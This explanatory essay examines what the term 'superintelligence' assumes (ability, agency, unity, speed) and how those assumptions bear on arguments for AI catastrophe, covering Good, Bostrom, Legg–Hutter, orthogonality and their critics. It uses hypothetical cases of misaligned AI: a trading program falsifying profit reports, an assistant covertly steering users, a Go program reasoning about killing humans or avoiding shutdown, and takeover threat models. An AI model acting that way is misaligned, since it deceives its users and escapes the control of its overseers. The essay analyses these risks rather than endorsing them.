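# What the word "superintelligence" assumes, and how that affects estimates of AI risk

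## What "superintelligence" has meant since 1965

Superintelligence is intellectual ability far beyond the best humans' across nearly all cognitive tasks. The word can also mean a system with that ability, today nearly always an artificial intelligence (AI). Mathematicians and philosophers discussed the idea for decades before it looked like something engineers might build. AI companies now name research teams after it, and in 2026 Donald Trump began pressing the technology industry to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

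Much of the writing on superintelligence concerns the danger that someone might build a system nobody can control. The definition specifies only a level of ability, but people who argue that the danger is real usually have in mind a system that also has its own goals, acts as a single agent, and arrives or works too fast for anyone to respond. Critics suspect them of taking these extra features for granted. Defenders answer that the early authors named the features openly and argued for them, a claim that is easy to check against what those authors wrote.

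### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first definition that people still quote. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

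Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962) had discussed motives, unity and speed as topics separate from ability. Some people objected that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. Good replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to feel something after all. Good thought the machines would save effort by communicating so closely that they acted as a single machine, which human committees cannot do because speech is slow. If the links were tight enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Good wanted there to be only one in the end, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict, and thought an American and a Russian machine would presumably decide to merge. Good also estimated that future electronic components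 would be about a million times as fast as neurons, and expected medicine to make giant strides every month. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Good's 1965 definition includes none of these features. A machine that only answered questions could satisfy it, and Good had called the machines "oracles" in 1962.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the standard term. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. He deliberately left the implementation open, so a superintelligence could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. It also need not be conscious.

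Bostrom did rule out companies and the scientific community because, he argued, they are not intellects and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. His definition therefore assumes some unity, since a superintelligence has to be *an* intellect, but he offers no test for when a network of computers counts as one.

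Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the idea. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out that Bostrom concedes that a preliminary version of the definition is vague, and complained that Bostrom declares AI dangerous without diagnosing its methods in any detail. The complaint has some force against predictions about particular machines, but less against the definition, because an argument meant to hold for every method of building a superintelligence cannot start from the details of one method.

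Neither of Bostrom's wordings mentions goals or actions, but other people's paraphrases do. In 2021 the Wikipedia article opened by calling a superintelligence a hypothetical agent, which is a stronger concept than Bostrom's. It then said the word may also describe a property of problem-solving systems, such as language translators or engineering assistants, whether or not they are agents that act in the world.

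### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes several forms of superintelligence, and they add different things to bare ability.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so a person with enough time could reach any thought it has. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, the outside world would seem very slow to such a system.

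A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, an online reference entry by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's condition that the whole must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A collective's advantage comes from numbers and organisation, which help most with tasks that people can split into parallel pieces. The guide *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. How much numbers add to research is an open question. One commenter on the guide counted significant advances, found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation.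 Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans, roughly as humans think better than other animals, and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. The companion entry *Quality superintelligence* adds that the system must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. This form is the closest to the ordinary meaning of ability.

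Bostrom distinguishes between the direct and indirect reach of the forms of superintelligence. They differ in the tasks they can do directly, but their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually produce the others. Doing so would take time and resources, and either the system's users or the system itself would still have to guide the effort.

Ability does not include speed or numbers, so Bostrom bases his case for them on digital hardware and software. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. Developers can copy a program as often as they like, and the copies could have well-aligned goals because they start out identical. The cultured brain tissue of the 1998 definition would have few of these advantages, however intelligent it was. Bostrom's case for speed and unity therefore depends in large part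 on how computers work, and a critic is right that the definition alone does not imply either.

The critic's claim that Bostrom hid them is weaker. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) allowed for both an abrupt, singular transition and a gradual, multipolar one, with power in many hands. The book has a separate chapter on how fast the transition might happen.

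### Better than whom?

The phrase "better than humans" is also ambiguous. By the loosest standard, a system is superhuman if it beats the best human at some task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. Good and Bostrom used a far stricter standard, which requires the system to beat every individual human at nearly everything. Others mean a system that outperforms humanity as a whole, with all its laboratories, armies and markets working together.

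Beating humanity as a whole takes far more ability than beating every individual. A system somewhat better than the best physicist, the best general and the best negotiator would still face billions of people who can pool their knowledge and who control the power stations. Some AI safety writers now use "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system that could outthink all of humanity, because they see people starting to use "superintelligence" for models that are merely very good at some kinds of programming. Some people who expect a badly aligned overwhelming superintelligence to kill everyone also accept that humanity could build and survive a system that is only better than any individual. Their main fear about the weaker system is that it might build an overwhelming one or turn itself into one.

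Measuring AI against humanity raises two problems. The first is that whether a system can overwhelm humanity depends partly on how well humanity defends itself, so a less intelligent machine might succeed against weak defences. Individual conquerors have taken over large parts of the world while being cleverer than their neighbours only in limited ways. Some people would therefore drop the reference to intelligence and speak of "takeover-capable" AI. The second problem is deciding what counts as a single system. A million copies of a model, each no better than a good engineer, may count as a million separate workers or one enormous one, depending on how well they coordinate. The fair comparison is then with the share of human intelligence that people can use together, which is much less than the total.

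From here on, "superintelligence" means ability far above the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, unless noted otherwise. Good and Bostrom used this standard, which doesn't specify how such a system would fare against all of humanity combined.

### What companies mean by it

Companies use the word more loosely, and in conflicting ways. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he declared that superintelligence was "now in sight" but set no level of ability that would count as reaching it. He describes a helper for each person, perhaps in a pair of glasses, that understands its owner's goals and helps to achieve them, including the goal of being a better friend. Rivals, he writes, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Meta's version would mean billions of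 superintelligences with goals set by their owners, which is nearly the opposite of the single self-directed machine in the classic warnings.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, starts from something close to the usual definition. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes superintelligence as going far beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. (AGI more commonly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.) Suleyman assumes that an ordinary superintelligence would keep improving itself, and says that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would contain it. Microsoft's alternative, "humanist superintelligence", tends towards particular domains and has limited autonomy. The leading example is medicine, where a Microsoft system scored 85 percent on the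 diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, compared with about 20 percent at most for doctors.

A system of that kind beats the best humans at one task. It is not a superintelligence by Good's or Bostrom's standard, and Suleyman's claim that it is easier to contain depends largely on that difference. He acknowledges a weakness in the plan, which is that developers of less safe systems might move faster and operate more freely. Another of his three applications, a companion for everyone that helps with learning and daily life, is hard to describe as confined to one domain.

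By the autumn of 2026 the word had also taken on a political meaning. In *SIgh*, the technology columnist M. G. Siegler (2026) described Trump's preferred term as a litmus test of loyalty for technology companies. According to the French survey *Qui utilise la terminologie « superintelligence » ?*, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg took up "superintelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". When the word replaces "AI", it no longer indicates any level of ability.

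Other statements from the same months use the older, more alarming sense. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Within Meta, then, the word refers both to a friendly assistant in a pair of glasses and to something humanity might be unable to control. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They treated superintelligence as a range with many levels, whereas Good and Bostrom had described it as a threshold.

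Other terms for advanced AI cause similar confusion. The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collected 101 definitions of 69 such terms because the choice of term can decide which systems a law covers. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI depends on some view of which abilities are worth having. For example, it objects to the economic standard in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "highly autonomous" matter as much for this report, because a system that did all the same work under close supervision would not be AGI in OpenAI's sense.

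### Amodei's list

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, separated the properties more carefully. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists the properties of "powerful AI" one at a time. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can work autonomously on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, which can work on unrelated jobs or collaborate. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, although the physical world may slow it down.

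A list lets a reader remove one item and see what is left. Without autonomy, Amodei's system would be a very good adviser. Limited to a single copy, it would be one extraordinary researcher and would hardly transform an economy. Amodei expects the items to arrive together, which is a forecast about how companies will build and run AI.

The autonomy item on Amodei's list is easy to confuse with agency. Agency means choosing actions, over many steps, because of their expected effect on a goal. An autonomous system works without supervision. It may show agency for days while it pursues a goal that a user gave it, then drop that goal when the job ends. Having goals that nobody gave it is a separate property, which Amodei's list does not include.

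### Four test cases

The definitions come apart most clearly when applied to particular systems.

A chess engine beats every human at chess but does nothing else, so it clearly falls short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, notes that AI can be superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic but subhuman at much else. Still, a chess engine chooses moves for their expected effect on the game, acts as a single system, and is extremely fast. A narrow form of agency, together with unity and speed, can evidently exist without general ability.

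People who call large companies superintelligent are right about the breadth of what companies can do, but about little else. A large company can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual can do, and it pursues aims under a single management. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, places corporations nearest to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence but well short of it, because he reserves the term for something far more powerful than present human groups. No number of employees can write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity, as Einstein did. Companies are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* observes that when someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the company responds only as fast as the one employee on the spot.

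A frontier model of late 2026 (one of the most capable AI models of its time) is harder to classify. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. Giella reports that Levent Alpoge of Anthropic described guiding the company's model Claude through the proof, so the case is better evidence of ability than of agency. Wang, reacting to the news, still wrote of superintelligence as something about to arrive. Models like this one are jagged, meaning far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The unevenness may last, since MIRI expects even general AI to specialise in some domains and neglect others. If so, a system could be superhuman at everything that matters for a particular danger, such as breaking into computers, and still not surpass humans at "nearly all cognitive tasks".

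The last case is an imaginary network of thousands of separate AI services, each far better than the best human at its own job, such as diagnosing illness, designing chips, drafting contracts or proving theorems. People decide which service to call and what to do with the answer. Together, the services cover nearly every cognitive task. Is the network a superintelligence? Bostrom allows ensembles of networked computers but requires an intellect, and here only the people who use the network plan for the whole. Good's remark about definition fits this case well, because the services are many machines if they are loosely linked but perhaps a single machine if the links are tighter.

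| Case | How far it exceeds humans | Agency | Unity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Beats the best human at one task | Within the game only | Yes | Very fast |
| Large company | Beats any individual at work that divides into parts | Yes, through its staff | Partly: one management, many minds | Slow |
| Frontier model, late 2026 | Beats the best humans in parts of mathematics and some other tasks | Depends on how people set it up | Copies share a design; common goals are a further question | Fast |
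| Network of specialised services | Beats any individual at nearly everything, if the services count together | None for the network as a whole | No, unless someone links the services tightly | Fast services, with people in between |

The network is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that ability brings the rest with it, because the network as described has only the ability. Whether it could stay that way, without drifting towards tighter links and more delegation, is a serious question about economics and engineering that we can't answer from the definition.

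### From ability to danger

Two more terms, misalignment and takeover, describe what people fear. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a trading program that developers reward for reported profits might learn to falsify the reports. The program may be very capable, and the problem is its goal. A takeover occurs when one or more AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. A misaligned system is not necessarily able to take over, and most of the misaligned systems one can imagine would cause minor trouble and be switched off.

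A standard argument for catastrophe moves from superintelligence to misalignment to takeover, and each step assumes something besides ability. Misalignment in this sense requires a system with goals that can go wrong, so the argument assumes agency. If a system only answers when someone asks, its users may still misuse it or believe a false answer, but those dangers are different and need other remedies.

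The argument also assumes unity, meaning that the systems act as one, whether through a shared design, shared goals or a single command. Many systems with conflicting goals might check one another or report one another to their owners, but a million copies with the same goal would not.

Finally, the word assumes speed, in one of two senses that writers often fail to distinguish. AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it too quickly for governments and companies to adapt. Or the finished system might think and act too quickly for anyone to step in once it began to misbehave.

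## The different senses of "intelligence" in arguments for catastrophe

Whether agency is an extra assumption depends on what "intelligence" means. People who argue about AI catastrophe use the word in at least four senses: performing tasks well (the task sense), pursuing goals effectively (the goal sense), learning quickly (the learning sense), and having the power to bring about outcomes (the power sense). A capable adult usually has the first three together, so everyday speech has little need to separate them. But someone can have some of these abilities without the others. An engineer with amnesia may solve hard problems while learning nothing new, a bright child learns fast but can't yet perform many tasks well, and a dull heir to a throne may have the power to start a war.

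Good and Bostrom defined superintelligence in the task sense, and a system can perform tasks well without having goals. The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence, however, uses the goal sense.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one idea, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals in many different environments. To define this mathematically, they imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

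Their example is a guessing game. In each round a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the player should always guess "one". If each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, "two" becomes the better guess, and an intelligent player would notice the bias and switch.

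An agent's universal intelligence is its average performance over all such environments, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
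- Σ (sigma) means adding up over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. (The coin game's prizes would have to shrink over time to qualify.)
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
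- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because it could change how the same agents rank.

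Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions led to reward and usually repeats the best ones scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the maximum score. Nobody can build AIXI, since no program can compute K in general. For the same reason, Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

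The formula measures only reward, so the definition assumes agency. Legg and Hutter considered a mind that has no objective, or no wish to act on one, but set it aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". A question-answering machine can still get a score if the environment rewards right answers, but a high score also requires planning. In one test environment, the agent earns a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down earns much more. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom.

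This is a limited kind of agency, however. The environment determines what earns reward, so a high-scoring agent would play chess in one environment and solve puzzles in another. The machine in the classic warnings pursues one final goal everywhere, whatever the people around it would like, and a high score on the Legg–Hutter measure does not imply that an agent has such a goal.

### Prediction and steering

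Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone. They divide intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is bringing about some outcomes instead of others. Their online supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains why they think the difference matters for safety.

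Predictions have an objective standard. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue. If the score is simply the probability given to whatever turns out to be true, the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Announcing 100 percent scores 0.8 on average, while announcing 80 percent scores 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the days when the sky is not blue.) If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the forecaster does best on average by announcing 80 percent, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited. AI developers train models with this logarithmic rule. Since there is only one reality to predict, good predictors that start with the same information tend to agree.

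Two systems can be equally good at steering and still pursue different outcomes, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. Judging how well a system steers therefore requires knowing its goal, just as we can't tell whether Alice is good at ordering pizza without knowing whether she likes pineapple. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more data and computing power will tend to correct an AI's false predictions but will not correct its goals.

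Legg and Hutter can rank all agents on one scale because their environments set the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares let the goal come from the system itself, which is closer to what people fear but means they can't rank all agents on one scale.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could build a superintelligence that only predicts. Predicting the physical world may require experiments, and experiments involve steering: a researcher who finds halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets has to change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next involves some steering.

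Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, calls the definition a sleight of hand that turns every intelligent system into an agent that shapes the world. The review points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that a weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts without controlling the weather. The weather example is a good one because the steering a predictor needs might stay within its own inquiries. Showing that the steering would spread beyond them requires a further argument.

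Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence assumes agency but nothing else that their argument needs, so the accusation that it hides the conclusion goes too far. By their own account, the chess program Stockfish steers and the stock market predicts, and neither is going to kill everyone. They also present the definition openly as a choice of vocabulary, and say they have no problem with people who define intelligence differently elsewhere.

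### Intelligence and power

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals has the awkward consequence that the most powerful people count as the most intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls giving roughly the Legg–Hutter definition and being told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would rank first in history. These people achieve so much because others obey them. By contrast, Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

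One remedy is to allow for resources. Intelligence Explosion's *playing taboo with intelligence* imagines that Bill Gates gives the author ten billion dollars. The money would let the author achieve far more goals without making the author more intelligent, so the page proposes dividing what an agent can achieve by the resources it uses. This lowers Stalin's score, because he had a state and an army. Legg and Hutter separate intelligence from success in a different way. In one of their examples, a player has learned that saying "yes" always earns ten dollars. Saying it a thirteenth time is intelligent, given what the player knows, even though the player is then shot.

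Dividing by resources works less well for trust and loyalty, because a politician's followers are a resource but winning them takes skill. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that charisma comes from the brain, just as engineering talent does, and that by "intelligence" they mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains. Bostrom's definition also includes social skills. A superintelligence in their sense would therefore be extremely good at gaining authority, though it would not start with any.

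Patel accepts that an AI could seek power and could have a politician's talents. But he objects that companies currently make AI smarter by training it on particular valuable jobs, such as coding, and that skill at those jobs is only loosely connected with power. This is a fair reason not to predict a takeover from better programming scores, but it applies less to a system that surpasses humans at nearly everything.

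### The classic argument in each sense

In its simplest form, the argument for catastrophe has four premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Its final goals may be almost anything.
3. It will seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal.
4. It will succeed.

If all four premises are true, building a superintelligence risks a takeover by a system with goals that nobody intended. The table shows which of them need separate support under each sense of "intelligence".

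| "Superintelligent" means | It is possible | Its goals may be anything | It will seek power | It will succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performs tasks far better than people | Plausible from the progress of AI | Needs support: it may have no goals | Needs support | Partly follows, if the tasks include strategy and persuasion |
| Pursues goals far better than people | Needs support: someone must build a system that pursues goals | Nearly follows, if the definition leaves the goal open | Needs support | Partly follows, but depends on its starting position |
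| Learns far faster than people | Plausible from the progress of AI | Needs support: it may have no goals | Needs support | Needs support: it must also have time and something to learn from |
| Has far more power than people | Needs support: this is now most of the argument | Needs support | Hardly matters | True by definition |

No sense of "intelligence" makes every premise of the argument easy to defend. In the power sense, a superintelligence would defeat humanity by definition, but the premise that superintelligence is possible then means that something able to overpower humanity is possible, which sceptics doubt. In the task sense, that premise becomes more plausible every year, but the next premise is about the goals of a system that may not have any.

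Someone equivocates if they establish the first premise using a sense of "intelligence" that is easy to satisfy, then rely on it in a more demanding sense. For example, a new mathematical proof by an AI is good evidence that AI can surpass humans at a task. It is weaker evidence that anyone will build a system that pursues its own goals across many environments, and almost no evidence about who would win a conflict between AI and humans.

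An argument that uses the goal sense throughout avoids the fallacy, but it has to defend a stronger opening premise and still show that the system would seek power and get it. Defenders of the classic argument say theirs does this. They base the claim about power-seeking on instrumental convergence, which concerns what most goals require and is not part of any definition of intelligence. They have also written at length about why intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

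### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It holds that an agent's intelligence does almost nothing to limit its final goals, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. In principle, a brilliant agent could want nearly anything, and so could a dim one. Bostrom used "intelligence" in the goal sense, specifying that he meant roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding means to ends.

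Others had already defended orthogonality. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways intelligence might make an AI kinder: the AI might find kindness useful, keep a kind disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient or unlikely unless the designers worked to bring it about. *General purpose intelligence* also argues for orthogonality, without relying on any general theory of motivation.

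Yudkowsky and Soares give a short version of the case in *Orthogonality*, another part of their supplement. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family will work out how to make them efficiently, and will not stop because cubes are boring. Suppose the same calculations directly controlled the actions of a different mind, one with no family and no need for money. That mind would make cubes for their own sake. It might understand ethics well enough to ace a written exam, but it would still choose whichever option produced the most cubes.

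The argument is persuasive, but it claims only that such a mind is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a space of possible designs that includes both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. How hard either kind would be to build is a separate question. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that the thesis also allows a superintelligent agent with narrow goals, and an agent that only wants to translate a page by noon would gain little from world domination.

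Readers often take the orthogonality thesis to prove more than that badly motivated AI is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that AI safety advocates move without justification from this claim to the claim that such AI is likely, or even certain, and that misleading language in the founding papers encourages this. Estimating the risk requires the stronger claim, which has to be based on evidence about how companies train AI and what goals result.

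### Would a superintelligence reconsider its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon grant both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They deny that the two claims can be combined, because each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". An AI that escapes human control needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. People with general intelligence sometimes think about their ends and change them, so a superintelligence presumably could as well.

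Müller and Cannon support this with an argument about what they call frames. A chess program has no information about anything beyond its board, so it is no threat however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, this system can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances, yet it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that the system could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

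The mathematician Olle Häggström replied two months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that a thought can be "accessible" to an agent in the sense that the agent can consider it, or in the sense that the agent would conclude it is true. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, since humans can, but it would not necessarily conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better when it makes no difference to the game.

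Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would agree to switch in some cases, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and offered a mountain of paperclips in return for obedience.

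The charge of equivocation fails because instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Even when the dangerous Go program has to look beyond the game, everything it has to realise is about means to an end. A con artist, similarly, can understand honesty very well and still see it only as something to exploit.

Müller and Cannon's underlying question is harder to dismiss. Häggström concedes that the reply would mostly fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but admits that part of the reply is circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) argues that even if the claim about motivation were true, it would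 not guarantee good behaviour, and that critics who think moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other misunderstand orthogonality. Objective morality might not protect humans either. If maximising pleasure were the true morality, a superintelligence that obeyed it might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

A more practical doubt is whether people will build the kind of AI Häggström describes, which has one clear final goal and therefore a reason to protect it. Häggström wonders whether humans have final goals at all, and suggests that we can change because we are confused about what we want. An AI with vague or conflicting goals might also revise them as it reflected, for better or worse. Which kind people build will depend on training, so neither side can settle the question by defining intelligence.

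### Three conceptions in one book

One critic of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues more broadly that the book's case depends on three different conceptions of intelligence. The first is the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans do. The second is a single quantity that can rise or fall, somewhat like IQ. The third, used in the chapter on goals, is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends.

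The critic matches these conceptions to steps in Bostrom's argument. A superintelligence would be good at designing AI because that is one of the tasks humans do. But its intelligence can grow explosively only if there is some quantity whose growth speeds up its own further growth, and a mixture of separate skills may not behave like that. Bostrom also gives the system six "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation and technology research, which require broad ability. The critic considers absurd goals plausible only for a narrow planner, and finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a system able to interpret poetry and ponder moral dilemmas would remain convinced that only paperclips matter.

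The part about absurd goals repeats Müller and Cannon's objection and has the same answer. A system that can do nearly everything humans do can also plan, so orthogonality applies to it unless its other skills give it new final goals. Human history isn't evidence that they would, since, as one reader replied to the critic, people with a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy have wanted terrible things.

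An argument can validly rely on different abilities of one system at different steps. For example, an argument that a burglar will rob a house may rely on his strength to force the window and his patience to open the safe. The argument fails only if the burglar lacks one of these abilities, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already includes the full range of abilities.

The objection to explosive growth is stronger, because being better than humans at designing AI does not guarantee that each improvement makes the next one easier. The same reader suggested that an AI could improve several separate skills at once, and the critic answered that self-sustaining growth would then be much less certain. Bostrom would need evidence that a few general factors drive most abilities, and whether they do is an empirical question. The four-premise argument does not require an explosion, since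 a system might become superintelligent slowly and still seek power. However, people would then have longer to respond, so the system would be less certain to succeed.

### Learning and competence

Good and Bostrom define superintelligence by what a skilled adult can do. Drexler, an engineer who proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, thinks this misses half of what people mean by "intelligence", the ability to learn. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Humans do both at once with the same brain, so the difference rarely matters for them.

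In AI the two are easy to separate. Developers can train a system, stop the training, and release a version that never changes. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, the rewards shape the system during training, and the finished system works without them. Developers can also pool the experience of thousands of copies and send every copy the same update. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* makes the same point and attributes the habit of imagining "the AI" as a being that rewrites itself while it works to anthropomorphism.

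Drexler cares about this because a system that keeps learning might stop behaving the way it did when its developers tested it. If competence required constant learning, every superintelligence would pose this risk. A fixed system is easier to test, and people can decide when to replace it.

The separation is less clean than Drexler suggests. In the Legg–Hutter framework, an agent is a fixed rule that takes the whole history of the interaction as input, so it can adapt without any change to the rule. A language model's internal settings likewise stay the same after release, but its behaviour can still change because it uses text from earlier in a conversation. An agent that keeps notes can build on weeks of work.

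Legg and Hutter would also not count competence alone as intelligence. They attribute the ability to solve a hard problem immediately to experience, and reserve "intelligence" for adapting as quickly as the problem allows. By that standard, an expert system that knew everything but could not adapt would not be very intelligent.

A system that plans superbly but never learns anything new could still be dangerous, because it could pursue a bad goal with the skills it had at release. Drexler's distinction between learning and competence therefore does not refute the classic argument. It does weaken versions that require the system to improve itself, because people can schedule and inspect improvement as a separate task. Whether the released system would have goals of its own depends on its training.

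## Whether greater capability brings goals of its own

The machine in the classic warnings makes plans, understands its own position in the world, persists from one task to the next, and has goals that nobody gave it. An AI system can have some of these agentic properties without the others, so whether greater capability produces them has to be settled separately for each one.

### The parts of agency

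Planning over many steps is the most familiar part. AlphaGo does it when it searches for a sequence of Go moves that leads to a win. A system has a model of its own situation if it represents, for example, that it is a program on a company's computers and that people can switch it off. AlphaGo has no such model, and neither does the chess program in Müller and Cannon's argument.

Persistence across tasks means that something, such as memories or unfinished aims, carries over when a task ends. The remaining part is having goals the user did not set. An assistant that looks for the cheapest flight is pursuing its user's goal. If training had accidentally left it preferring one airline, and it steered users there, that goal would be its own.

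| System | Plans over many steps | Models its own situation | Persists across tasks | Has goals its user did not set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Within the game | No | No | No |
| Chatbot that drafts a business plan | Perhaps, while writing | Partly | Only if the developer adds a memory | Not by design |
| Agent that runs someone's office for months | Yes | Largely | Yes | Not by design |
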